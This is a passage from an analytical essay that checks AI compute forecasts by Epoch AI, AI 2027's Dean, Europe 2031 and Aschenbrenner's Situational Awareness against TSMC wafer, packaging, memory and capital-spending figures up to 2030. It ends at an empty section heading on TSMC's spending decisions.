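The 80% figure assumes that a company spends as much computing power serving last year's models as it spent training them. If training grows 4x a year, serving takes about a quarter of this year's total and leaves about three-quarters for training, which Epoch AI puts at 80%. The argument is slightly circular, since it assumes the 4x growth that Epoch AI is trying to test. With growth of 2.5x a year, training would get 60%, a small change compared with the 20-fold difference between the bottom and top of the range.

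Most of that range comes from the growth rate of dies, as a rough reconstruction shows. The table below starts with 2 million H100s made in 2024 and applies the 44% improvement in performance and the 26% share. It also estimates how many wafers the chips would need, using Epoch AI's figure of 28 good H100 dies per wafer. The last column compares that number with a supply of leading-edge wafers that starts at 2.2 million in 2024 and grows 12% a year, a rate near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

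| Growth in dies per year | Dies made in 2030 (2024 = 1) | H100e for one run, end of 2029 | H100e for one run, end of 2030 | Wafers needed in 2030 | Share of leading-edge wafers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 4.8 | 26M | 48M | 0.34M | 8% |
| 1.6x | 17 | 60M | 138M | 1.2M | 28% |
| 2x | 64 | 158M | 455M | 4.6M | 105% |

The H100e columns come close to Epoch AI's 20, 100 and 400 million, so the simple version captures most of what the model does. The results depend heavily on a growth rate that nobody could know in 2024. After six years, annual output is 13 times higher with growth of 2x a year than with 1.3x. Epoch AI says its inputs combine published evidence with its own guesses and intuitions.

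In the middle row, the number of dies grows 1.6x a year and performance per die grows 1.44x, so computing output grows 2.3x a year. *AI 2027* projects the same overall rate, with slightly faster growth in silicon and slightly slower growth in performance.

The calculation may be too generous because the 44% is a trend in performance per chip, while the 30–100% applies to dies of a fixed size. Some of the improvement from the H100 to the two-die B200, for example, comes from having more silicon. If future chips keep up the 44% trend partly by adding silicon, applying it to every die counts the extra silicon twice.

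### Why wafers did not seem to be a limit

Epoch AI argued that GPUs used too few wafers for wafer supply to be the main constraint, even though fabs are the most expensive and slowest part of the supply chain to build. It estimated that in early 2024 TSMC was making about 130,000 wafers a month on its 5 nm processes and 50,000 on 3 nm, or 2.2 million a year in total. Two million H100s would need only about 71,000 wafers, less than 5% of a year's 5 nm output and about 3% of the two combined.

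Nvidia could therefore expand many times by taking wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. Epoch AI assumed that leading-edge production would grow 5–20% a year from between 100,000 and 330,000 wafers a month, so that fabs would make a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030. About 20% would go to data-centre GPUs. Its model caps GPU production at the number of wafers available, but Epoch AI reports that the cap has no significant effect by 2030.

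GPUs start with a small share of leading-edge wafers, so a forecast can reasonably ignore wafer supply for a few years, but how many depends on the growth rate. In the middle row of the table, GPUs take 28% of leading-edge wafers in 2030 and about 14% of those made from 2024 to 2030, which is compatible with Epoch AI's assumption. In the bottom row, they need more wafers than fabs would produce. Ignoring wafer supply is therefore reasonable for the middle of the projected range but not near the top, unless fabs grow faster than 12% a year.

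The starting share was also too low, because it counted H100s but not Google's TPUs or other accelerators. In Epoch AI's later data on chip components, accelerators accounted for 7.1% of leading-edge wafers in 2024. Starting from 7.1%, the growth rates in the middle row would bring the share to about 60% in 2030, rather than 28%.

Epoch AI thought it plausible that GPUs would take over leading-edge chip production, but left this scenario out of its main projection. Apple had set a precedent for one customer dominating a new process by using about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023, and GPUs are profitable enough for Nvidia to outbid Apple and Qualcomm.

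Only for its upper bound, Epoch AI's projection assumes that TSMC allocates all its wafers on 5 nm and finer processes to GPUs from 2024 to 2030, with no shortage of packaging or memory. The largest training run could then reach between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, compared with 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ in the main projection.

### From spending to capacity

The weakest step is the estimate of how fast fabs could expand if TSMC spent much more. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's capital spending (what it pays for buildings and machines) grew 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Epoch AI then supposed that TSMC might raise spending 50% a year to keep up with growth in AI servers, and inferred that capacity could grow 27% a year.

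A footnote gives the method. Epoch AI treats production as proportional to spending raised to some fixed power, so that faster growth in one means proportionally faster growth in the other. The historical ratio is 8/15, and 8/15 of 50% is 27%. The footnote does this for spending growth of 30–70% and gets capacity growth of 16–37%. (Working it out with compound growth makes the power 0.55 and lowers the 27% to 25%, which hardly matters.)

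TSMC's capacity figures are consistent with the 8%. Its *Business Scope* gives a capacity of 8.18 million wafers for 2014, with smaller wafers converted to their 12-inch equivalent, and its *Operational Highlights* gives 16–17 million for 2023. The midpoint of that range implies growth of 8.1% a year.

The 15% is less certain because spending varies so much from year to year. TSMC's spending rose from $9.52 billion in 2014 (Taipei Times) to $30.4 billion in 2023 (TSMC's annual filing), an average of 13.8% a year. A trend line fitted to all ten years of figures from the data site TickerLeague gives about 18%. Depending on which rate is used, 50% growth in spending would mean 22% to 29% growth in capacity.

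The footnote refers to production, which also differs from capacity. In 2023 TSMC had capacity for 16–17 million wafers but made only 11–12 million, because customers were working through unsold chips. Its output grew about 8% a year from 2014 to 2022, but only 4% a year from 2014 to 2023. In 2025 TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers, still slightly fewer than the 15.3 million it reported for 2022.

A more basic problem is that the footnote compares a flow, yearly spending, with a stock, the capacity built up over decades. A year's spending pays for the capacity added that year or, allowing for construction time, a year or two later, so it is better to compare spending with added capacity. TSMC reported adding about 0.7 million wafers of yearly capacity in 2020 and about 0.9 million in 2024. The other additions in the table are the differences between consecutive years' capacity.

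| Year | Capital spending | Yearly capacity added | Spending per wafer of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $9.5 billion | 0.87M wafers | $11,000 |
| 2020 | about $18 billion | 0.7M wafers | about $25,000 |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | about 1M wafers | about $30,000 |
| 2024 | about $30 billion | 0.9M wafers | $33,000 |

TSMC spent about three times as much in 2024 as in 2014 but added almost the same number of wafers. Much of the extra money went into more complicated processes, since a 3 nm wafer needs far more expensive equipment than a 28 nm wafer. Hwang noted in DIGITIMES that TSMC's capital spending rose from 30% of revenue in 2015–2018 to around 40% as the industry moved to EUV machines.

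The last column is crude because capital spending also covers packaging lines and fabs that hadn't opened yet, and because TSMC had little reason to add capacity quickly after the 2023 slump. Still, the table doesn't seem to show a stable relationship between growth in spending and growth in capacity.

If TSMC started from $30 billion of spending and capacity of about 17.4 million wafers in 2024, and raised spending 50% every year, it would be spending about $340 billion a year by 2030. Total capacity would grow an average of 17% a year over the six years if a wafer of yearly capacity kept costing $33,000. If that cost kept rising about 12% a year, as it did between 2014 and 2024, capacity would grow an average of 12% a year. Both rates are far below 27% because the additions start out small compared with TSMC's existing capacity and take years to become large relative to it.

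If the spending growth continued, capacity growth would eventually pass 27%. With a constant cost per wafer, it would already be 29% in 2030 and would keep rising towards 50%. The footnote's rule therefore overstates growth in the first years, which a forecast to 2030 depends on, and understates it in the distant future.

Such growth in spending has some precedent. TickerLeague's figures show TSMC's spending almost tripling between 2018 and 2021, or about 43% a year. But six years of 50% annual growth is an 11-fold increase, which would require far more from TSMC's suppliers. TSMC warns investors that it buys its equipment from a limited number of suppliers, often with long delivery times. Those suppliers could probably provide a tenth more lithography machines, but to provide 11 times as many they would have to build factories too, and the historical ratio doesn't show how quickly they could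 do that. TSMC hasn't yet attempted such an expansion. Its spending was roughly flat in 2024 and rose about 37% in 2025, to $40.9 billion.

The 27% figure hardly distorts the final projection because Epoch AI didn't use it directly. Its growth range for leading-edge wafers goes up to only 20% a year, and the calculation from the cost of added capacity gives 12–17%, which is within that range.

Epoch AI derived a growth rate for leading-edge wafers from TSMC's total capacity, most of which is on older processes. This is the bigger problem with the range, and it skews the range in the opposite direction.

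Capacity on new processes has kept growing much faster than total capacity, as it did in the 2000s. According to the Taipei Times, TSMC vice president Chin Yung-pei expected in 2015 that capacity on the 16 nm and 20 nm processes would double that year and rise another 50% the next. The company's total capacity was to grow only 10% a year from 2013 to 2017. The same was true in 2023, when the increase in capacity came mainly from 3 nm and 5 nm.

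If TSMC's annual capacity kept growing by 0.9 million wafers each year, as it did in 2024, and all of the increase went to leading-edge processes, its leading-edge capacity would rise from 2.2 million wafers in 2024 to 7.6 million in 2030. That is growth of 23% a year, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range. Some of the new capacity will go to older specialty processes, so leading-edge growth would be lower than this. Even so, fabs could probably supply more leading-edge wafers than Epoch AI assumed without an extraordinary increase in spending.

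If Epoch AI's count of 71,000 wafers in 2024 were right, the number of H100-sized dies could double every year until 2030 and still use only 60% of a supply of 7.6 million wafers. The later estimate puts accelerators' share at 7.1% of the 2.2 million wafers made in 2024, or about 156,000. Six years of doubling from that number would take about 10 million wafers, more than the supply.

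## The AI 2027 compute forecast and its later revisions

Epoch AI's 2024 projection covers a wide range of growth rates up to 2030. For *AI 2027*, Dean used many of the same supplier figures but chose a single growth rate and ended the detailed forecast in 2027. He estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e installed in March 2025 and forecast 100 million by the end of 2027, which he gives as growth of 2.25x a year.

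That rate combines 1.35x annual growth in performance per unit of AI chip area with 1.65x annual growth in the chip area produced. Their product, 2.23x, is strictly the growth rate of yearly output, but in Dean's table the installed stock grows at close to the same rate.

### Better chips: 1.35x a year

Dean takes the 1.35x from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and checks it by comparing Nvidia's H100 with its Rubin chip, which he expected to be standard three years later. Rubin's 2.5-fold improvement per unit of area works out to 1.36x a year.

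He made this estimate before Nvidia published detailed specifications for Rubin. Starting from the B200, the chip between the two, he allowed 1.2x for a larger silicon area, 1.7x for TSMC's move from a 5 nm-class process to 3 nm, and 1.1x for everything else. Those factors multiply to 2.24x, slightly less than the 2.4x improvement he uses. Using 2.24x instead would lower the yearly rate only from 1.36x to 1.33x.

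The check also assumes that Nvidia's best chips improve at the same rate as the average AI chip. Dean argues that this is reasonable because Nvidia makes most of the chips and rivals such as Google depend on the same advances at TSMC.

### More chips: 1.65x a year

Dean considered how fast the supply of wafers, packaging and HBM could grow, and concluded that packaging and HBM would set the limit.

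For packaging, Dean started from the 2.5x increase in TSMC's capacity in 2024. TSMC planned to expand by only 1.6x a year through 2026, but Dean thought it would beat its plan and manage 2x. He then divided by 1.2 each year because newer chips are harder to package. TSMC would have to stack dies, for example, which lowers yields and means changing the production lines. This gave 1.67x a year, which he rounded to 1.65x.

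HBM production lines had reportedly expanded 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix, which has about 60% of the market, projected that demand would grow 1.6x a year. Dean again assumed 2x growth and divided by 1.2, this time because memory makers were moving from stacks of 8 chips to stacks of 12 and 16.

The two adjustments nearly cancel out, so treating the suppliers' planned growth as the growth in finished chips would have given almost the same result. A summary diagram on AI 2027's *Research* page gives 1.6x for both packaging and HBM.

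The forecast is less reliable than this agreement suggests, because one adjustment could be wrong while the other is right. If the work gets harder as Dean expected but suppliers only keep to their plans, chip production grows 1.33x a year. The table applies different assumptions to Dean's 2024 starting point but keeps his figures for performance per unit of area and for retired chips.

| Assumption | Net growth in chip area per year | H100-sized chips made in 2027 | Output in 2027 (H100e) | Installed at end of 2027 (H100e) |
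|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned 1.6x, divided by 1.2 | 1.33x | 13M | 31M | about 60M |
| Planned 1.6x, no deduction | 1.6x | 23M | 54M | about 92M |
| Dean: 2x, divided by 1.2 | 1.65x | 25M | 60M | 100M |
| 2024's 2.5x repeated, divided by 1.2 | 2.1x | 50M | 119M | about 176M |

Dean gives no data for the 1.2 deduction, which may be too small for memory. If "production" means the number of memory chips that factories make, doubling the height of a stack from 8 to 16 chips over three years multiplies the number needed per stack by 1.26 each year. That exceeds the whole deduction even before any loss of yield. Taller stacks hold more memory, so designers could in principle use fewer of them, but Dean's hardware table has Nvidia going from 8 stacks on the B200 to 12 on a Rubin chip in 2027. The deduction makes more sense if the 2x refers to finished stacks.

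### Whether one year supports three more

Dean expects suppliers to beat their plans because of the 2.5x growth in 2024, but that growth was largely planned. The plans Epoch AI had reported implied that CoWoS capacity would grow about 2.3x that year, and HBM makers had expected to at least double their shipments. Suppliers showed in 2024 that they could expand very fast when they decided to, but this is not quite evidence that they build much more than they say they will.

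Growth in 2024 also had special causes. Packaging started from a small base, and memory makers got much of their increase by converting existing DRAM lines. If CoWoS capacity doubled each year for three more years, it would reach about 270,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, more than three times the eventual capacity of the packaging plant TSMC opened in 2023.

A supplier's plan depends on expected sales as well as on how much it could build. Dean points out that TSMC was expecting demand for AI chips to grow 50% a year, which would give it little reason to double its packaging lines. TSMC could raise its plan if demand turned out much stronger, and packaging lines are quicker and cheaper to add than fabs.

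One year of 2.5x growth is therefore weak support for three years of 2x growth. It better supports the 1.65x that Dean uses, because that rate requires suppliers to only slightly exceed their plans, provided those plans already allow for harder manufacturing. Epoch AI's first count of chip sales seems roughly in line with the forecast so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of more than 15 million H100e, compared with Dean's 18 million for the end of 2025.

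### Wafers before and after 2027

Wafer supply barely constrains the forecast up to 2027. Dean estimated from TSMC's revenue and prices that the company made about 2.5 million wafers on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips at 28 working chips per wafer. He assumed that AI companies bought the equivalent of 2 million, or about 3%. His main table instead lists 3 million for that year, which would make the share 4%. TSMC was also reportedly running some of these lines at 70% of capacity.

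With a share that low, AI chip production could double every year through 2027 and still leave wafers to spare. Dean estimates that the share would reach at most about 40% by then, even if TSMC added no capacity. Four doublings from 3% would give 48%, not 40%, but he also expected capacity to grow about 15% a year, which lowers the figure to 27%.

The share of wafers stays smaller at the forecast growth rate. The 25 million H100-sized chips forecast for 2027 would need about 0.9 million of 4.4 million wafers, or 20%. Dean's numbers imply shares of 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025, almost exactly what Epoch AI later estimated for those years.

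After 2027, Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. He gives no calculation for this, and it doesn't follow from his other figures. If AI chips took 20% of wafers in 2027 and production kept growing 1.65x a year while wafer capacity grew 1.15x, their share would reach 60% in 2030 and 87% in 2031, so there would be enough wafers until 2032. If production grew 1.25x a year from 2027, AI chips would take only 26% of wafers in 2030.

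The 1.25x is more plausible as a rate for the 2030s, when AI chips can't gain much more share and have to grow at nearly the same rate as the fabs. Applying it from 2028 assumes that phone and PC makers keep most of their wafers. They might, for example if TSMC wants to keep a variety of customers, but Dean doesn't argue for this.

### What depends on the scenario's AI progress

Dean treats chip production and the division of chips between companies as largely independent of the events in *AI 2027*. His estimates of how the leading company uses its chips depend much more on the scenario. In his forecast, that company's compute grows 40-fold by the end of 2027, because the world's installed stock grows 10-fold and the company's share of it grows 4-fold.

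One number in the production forecast depends directly on the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI systems automate coding in March 2027 and leading companies begin to automate chip design. Dean expects the main result to be many new chips specialised for inference (running trained models). He therefore assumes that the average chip made in 2027 has 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, rather than the 2.2 times that the historical trend would give. This adds about 5 million H100e to the year's output and 5% to the installed stock.

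Even this small allowance fits badly with the rest of his forecast. The inference chip he sketches for 2027 has 60 times the area of an H100 but only 100 times its computing power, which is 1.7 times the performance per unit of area. Making more of these chips would lower the average. Their advantage is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data. Each has as much bandwidth as 200 H100s, but the H100e measure doesn't include it.

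The timing is doubtful too. Dean himself expects hardware that AI systems invent in mid-to-late 2027 to be widely used only in 2028. *AI 2027* also describes a huge industrial expansion run by advanced AI, but the expansion comes too late to contribute to the 100 million H100e.

The forecast also depends indirectly on AI progress, because buyers need money for the chips. Dean projects that yearly spending on AI data centres will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, and that the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion to $140 billion. He expects AI developers with revenues in the tens of billions to keep demand growing.

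The production forecast depends on AI products selling well in 2025 and 2026, which is a weaker condition than superhuman AI. Suppliers have to order equipment for 2027 well in advance, when the leading company in the scenario is selling good but unremarkable AI agents. If AI products had sold badly in 2025 and 2026, TSMC would have had no reason to exceed its packaging plan, however sound Dean's analysis of the supply chain was.

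### From 435 GW to 300 GW

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since lowered its compute forecast for the years up to 2030. The evidence for this comes from another scenario, *Europe 2031*, about Europe's position in a world of rapidly improving AI. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen et al., 2026) draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work and gives computing power in gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

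Juijn and colleagues attribute a forecast of 435 GW by 2030 to the AI Futures Project's 2025 spreadsheet. They expect slower growth, "in line with their own forthcoming work", and project about 370 GW by 2031. An undated draft of the *Europe 2031* forecast gives the AI Futures Project's newest figure as 300 GW by 2030, which Juijn and colleagues extended by a year to 373 GW using a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off.

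The original forecast of 435 GW doesn't seem to include the slowdown that Dean predicted. In his table, installed capacity rises by 33 GW in 2027, to 62 GW. If chip production then grew 1.25x a year, capacity would reach about 245 GW by the end of 2030. With continued growth of 1.65x a year, it would reach about 405 GW, which is much closer to 435. (Both results ignore retired chips and assume that power use per unit of chip area rises 7% a year, because Dean projects that performance per unit of area will grow 1.35x a year and energy efficiency 1.26x.) The later, lower forecast may therefore come partly from applying a limit that Dean had already described in 2025.

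The cut from 435 GW to 300 GW lowers forecast capacity by about a third, but it lowers expected growth by much more because the two figures have different starting points. Dean's table has 15 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025, while Juijn and colleagues put the capacity at about 30 GW.

| Path | End of 2025 | Final level | Total growth | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 spreadsheet | 15 GW | 435 GW (2030) | 29-fold | 1.96x |
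| Dean's table, then 1.25x growth in chip production | 15 GW | about 245 GW (2030) | 16-fold | 1.75x |
| AI Futures Project, revised | 30 GW | 300 GW (2030) | 10-fold | 1.58x |
| *Europe 2031* | 30 GW | 373 GW (2031) | 12-fold | 1.52x |

The table treats each final figure as a year-end level and starts the revised path at the 30 GW from *Europe 2031*. On that basis, the AI Futures Project lowered its forecast of five-year growth from 29-fold to 10-fold.

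Dean's forecast in H100e is a better guide to what he expected from chip factories than his forecast in gigawatts, because his table seems to understate the power that a given number of chips requires. He assumed that a data centre needed about 750 W for each H100e in 2025, including cooling and other overheads, but dividing 30 GW by 15 million H100e gives 2 kW. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The higher starting point therefore doesn't mean that factories made twice as many chips as Dean expected.

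### Why the authors lowered the path

Juijn and colleagues expect yearly growth in computing capacity to continue falling, from 3.4x in the past and about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031. They attribute this to supply-chain bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography machines. They adopted the AI Futures Project's lower path, so the same reason probably explains that path, though the AI Futures Project may have had others.

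Growth of 2.2x is faster than Dean expected for the present, since his table has data-centre power growing 1.9x in 2026. The downward revision therefore comes from expectations for later in the decade, not from disappointing growth so far.

The 1.25x for 2031 in *Europe 2031* measures something different from Dean's 1.25x after 2027. Dean's figure is growth in yearly chip production, and computing output would grow faster, about 1.7x a year, as chips improved. The *Europe 2031* figure is growth in total installed capacity, measured in gigawatts. It appears to come from the logistic curve, since an increase from 300 GW to 373 GW is 1.24x. Growth on a logistic curve slows by construction, so the 1.25x isn't an independent estimate of what factories could add in 2031.

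Juijn and colleagues' own EUV estimates don't require growth to slow that much either. They estimate that the world's EUV machines could in theory support 780–870 GW of new AI capacity between 2026 and 2031, and their forecast would use a little over 40% of it. Supply would hold growth to their forecast only if other chips kept a large part of the machines' output, or if something else, such as memory, ran short first.

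Forecasters who start from electricity expect much less. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the world's data centre capacity at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Those 90 GW would bring AI's capacity from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 120 GW, less than half of the AI Futures Project's revised figure. The agency's reasons overlap with Dean's. It lowered its outlook because of shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

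Enverus, an energy research company, also has a lower forecast, of 25 GW of AI chips produced in 2030. Reaching 300 GW would require adding an average of 54 GW of data-centre capacity every year from 2026 to 2030. Part of the gap between 25 GW and 54 GW may be because Enverus counts only the chips' own power.

Forecasts based on chip supply have tended to be higher. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) calculated that AI data centres would need 68 GW in 2027, close to Dean's 62 GW, if chip supply kept growing exponentially. But RAND was also extrapolating recent growth, so its agreement with Dean is weak evidence that the growth could last.

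The AI Futures Project moved its AI timelines earlier in April 2026, despite the lower compute path (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In the older takeoff models that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews, computing power for experiments is one of the inputs to AI research, so fewer chips should mean slower progress if nothing else changes. But Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace an AI company's human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons listed in the update all concern AI systems' performance on coding tasks, not chip supply.

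The later years of the compute path now matter more to the AI Futures Project's scenarios than they did in 2025. *AI 2027* reaches its decisive events before Dean expected wafers to slow chip production. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the organisation's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the US and Chinese governments act to delay it. A scenario with that date needs chip factories to keep expanding for three years after Dean's table ends, through the period when he expected growth in chip production to fall to 1.25x.

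## Situational Awareness and the argument that money can buy capacity

Dean and Epoch AI started from what suppliers planned to build, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from how much computing power AI companies would want. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that these companies would pay for whatever factories were needed to supply it.

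### The path to 2030

The chapter first follows the largest training cluster, the biggest group of chips that a company links together to train a model. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4's cluster in 2022 had the power of about 10,000 H100s, cost around $500 million and drew 10 MW. He assumes that the largest cluster keeps growing tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year. By 2030 it would have 100 million H100e, cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 GW, more than 20% of US electricity production. (He thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI.)

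The rough worldwide estimate in *Situational Awareness* is a better guide to what factories would have to make. In it, total AI investment roughly doubles each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030. AI chips use 5–10% of leading-edge wafers in 2024. They would need the equivalent of 25% of 2024 leading-edge output by 2026, all of it by 2028, and four times as much by 2030.

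Converting those percentages into wafers depends on which nodes he counts as leading-edge. A footnote gives TSMC's monthly capacity as 150,000 wafers at 7 nm, 150,000 at 5 nm and 100,000 at 3 nm. At the footnote's assumed 35 H100s per wafer, the 5–10 million H100e he expected in 2024 would take 143,000 to 286,000 wafers. That is 5–10% of a year's output at 5 nm and 3 nm (3 million wafers), but 3–6% if 7 nm is included (4.8 million). The table therefore uses 3 million. Its last two columns also assume that phones, PCs and other products keep the 2.8 million wafers they had in 2024.

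| Year | AI investment | Wafers for AI chips | All leading-edge wafers | Growth in all wafers per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150B | about 0.2M | 3.0M | |
| 2026 | $500B | 0.75M | 3.5M | 1.08x |
| 2028 | $2T | 3M | 5.8M | 1.28x |
| 2030 | $8T | 12M | 14.8M | 1.60x |

Production of wafers for AI grows about 1.9x a year over the six years, and 2x a year from 2026. Total leading-edge wafer production grows 1.3x a year on average, but most of the expansion comes between 2028 and 2030, when fabs would have to add 9 million wafers of yearly output, three times their total 2024 output.

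Aschenbrenner reaches a similar rate with a rougher estimate. He writes that TSMC had about doubled in five years and would need to expand at least twice as fast. Doubling every two and a half years means growing 1.32x a year. But he measured the past doubling by revenue. TSMC's wafer capacity had grown only about 8% a year, so growth of about 30% a year would be more than three times its usual pace.

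The wafer figures also leave out any improvement in the chips. At 35 H100s per wafer, 3 million wafers give 105 million H100e, which matches the "~100M" that Situational Awareness lists for 2028 and assumes a wafer in 2028 is no better than one in 2024. If performance per unit of area improved 1.35x a year, as Dean assumed, the 420 million H100e implied for 2030 would need about 2 million wafers instead of 12 million, and AI's wafer use would grow only 1.4x a year. The wafer figures are a spending forecast converted at 2024 prices, so the 12 million figure makes sense only if buyers spend $8 trillion and get far more computing power for it than the table lists.

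### What the fabs would cost

Aschenbrenner estimates that a new TSMC "Gigafab" making 100,000 wafers a month costs around $20 billion. He expects TSMC to need dozens of them, and thinks the total could pass $1 trillion once memory, packaging and networking are included. But his own wafer figures imply only about ten Gigafabs, costing $200 billion, since an extra 11.8 million wafers a year is about 980,000 a month.

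This price is probably much too low. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* gives $25–35 billion for a modern 2 nm fab that handles about 20,000 wafers a month, which is about 7.5 times as expensive per wafer. On these figures, the same expansion would take 49 fabs and cost about $1.5 trillion for the logic chips alone.

Even so, $1.5 trillion spread over several years is modest compared with $8 trillion of AI investment in 2030 alone. If buyers have the $8 trillion, they could afford the fabs even if the estimate of fab costs is far too low.

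### Why capacity would follow demand

That money has to come from AI products, or at least be expected to. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. Aschenbrenner extrapolated this to $10 billion by early 2025 and noted that the same pace would take a company to $100 billion by mid-2026. He expected a firm such as Google or Microsoft to reach that level around then, and total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Beyond that, he argued that employers pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, so an AI that automated even a fraction of their work would earn enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

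*Situational Awareness* argues that societies have mobilised on this scale before. Investing $1 trillion a year would take about 3% of US GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan and Apollo programmes in their peak years. British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of one year's GDP over the 1840s, and telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades, and governments borrowed even larger sums in the world wars.

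These are good precedents for spending $1 trillion. They are much weaker for the $8 trillion projected for 2030, which is about a quarter of US GDP and has to be compared with wartime spending or with everything China builds. They also show only that the money can be spent, and how quickly spending raises output varies widely between industries. US aircraft makers doubled production every year during the Second World War, but partly in converted car factories. Both the railway and telecoms booms ended in crashes that ruined many of the people who had paid for the construction, and a chipmaker deciding whether to build would worry about the same outcome.

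The final step in the argument is that TSMC and its suppliers build what the buyers want. Aschenbrenner thought this would be "intense, but doable". He expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips, and packaging and memory to be tighter than wafers in the near term. But TSMC expected AI demand to grow "only" 50% a year, and he suggested that the biggest obstacle might be TSMC not even trying.

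### The fab CapEx overhang

A year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean made a stronger version of the argument, using money that companies had already earned. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, they wrote that Nvidia's 2025 earnings, about $100 billion, could pay for the previous three years of TSMC's capital spending. That figure roughly matches TSMC's spending from 2023 to 2025, which totals $101 billion, including the $40.9 billion it reports for 2025.

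They call this a "fab CapEx overhang". TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years, which is $30 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Nvidia's chips used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, so their share of that yearly cost was about $6 billion, and Nvidia earned $200 billion in revenue from them. If fabs are such a small part of what customers pay for AI hardware, customers could pay for many more of them.

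The $6 billion figure understates the cost of expansion, because someone has to pay for a new fab before it makes anything. To double Nvidia's supply, TSMC would need to duplicate 20% of its $150 billion investment, which is $30 billion, or more because newer fabs cost more. Nvidia would also need twice as much memory, which TSMC doesn't make. Still, $30 billion is less than a third of what Nvidia earned in a year.

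Dwarkesh Patel and Dean don't expect Nvidia to build fabs itself. They propose that higher prices would persuade suppliers to expand. They use the example of gas turbines, because turbine makers expanded massively in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. The three largest expect about $100 billion from turbine sales over five years and invest about $5 billion a year. If data-centre companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment, and power would still be only about 14% of the cost of a data centre. Buyers could tell a nervous supplier that two years of enormous margins would pay for a new factory, whatever happened afterwards.

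The same calculation applies to TSMC. The essay estimates that TSMC earned about $30 billion from AI chips in 2025, so doubling the price would have given it another $30 billion, as much as its capital spending in 2024.

One commenter objected that these numbers don't show whether the fabs TSMC was already building would be enough. The objection has some merit, because the overhang shows only that customers could afford more fabs. It doesn't show whether they need them, how soon the fabs could open, or whether TSMC would agree to build them.

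### Why TSMC holds back

In *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery blames the chip shortage on TSMC's earlier investment decisions. He writes that the company's capital spending jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat and even fell in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT's success was sharply increasing its customers' spending. Because a fab takes years to build, the shortage came later. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said that month that cloud companies told him TSMC's chips were their bottleneck, ahead of power, which had worried Aschenbrenner more.

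Thompson thinks TSMC is behaving rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which remain if demand disappears. If TSMC builds too little, its customers lose sales, while TSMC loses only some growth. If it builds too much, TSMC pays for the empty fabs and has to cut prices for years. Wei said he was "very nervous" about a plan to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and that carelessness would be a "big disaster".

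If TSMC spent an extra $50 billion on fabs that stayed completely empty, writing them off over five years would cost it $10 billion a year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives an operating margin of 58.7% for the third quarter, or about $27 billion of operating profit on revenue of $46.7 billion. At that rate, the empty fabs would use up about 9% of a year's operating profit. A 10% price cut would cost more, about $19 billion a year at the same level of sales.

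Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, a consultancy's analysis, is more pessimistic and claims that fabs lose money when they run below 75–80% of capacity. That may be true of a new fab that still has all its equipment to pay off, but it can't be true of TSMC as a whole, which remained very profitable in 2023 while using only around 70% of its capacity. By 2026, TSMC could survive a fairly large mistake.

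Thompson's argument holds even if TSMC isn't at risk of ruin, as long as it gains little by hurrying. That seems right while TSMC has no serious rival, because a customer who can't get enough wafers in 2028 will probably still be waiting in 2029. He concludes that begging TSMC won't work and that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make it build faster. But both need large customers to become competitive, and the large customers don't want to risk their chips on an unproven process.

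### What TSMC has decided to spend

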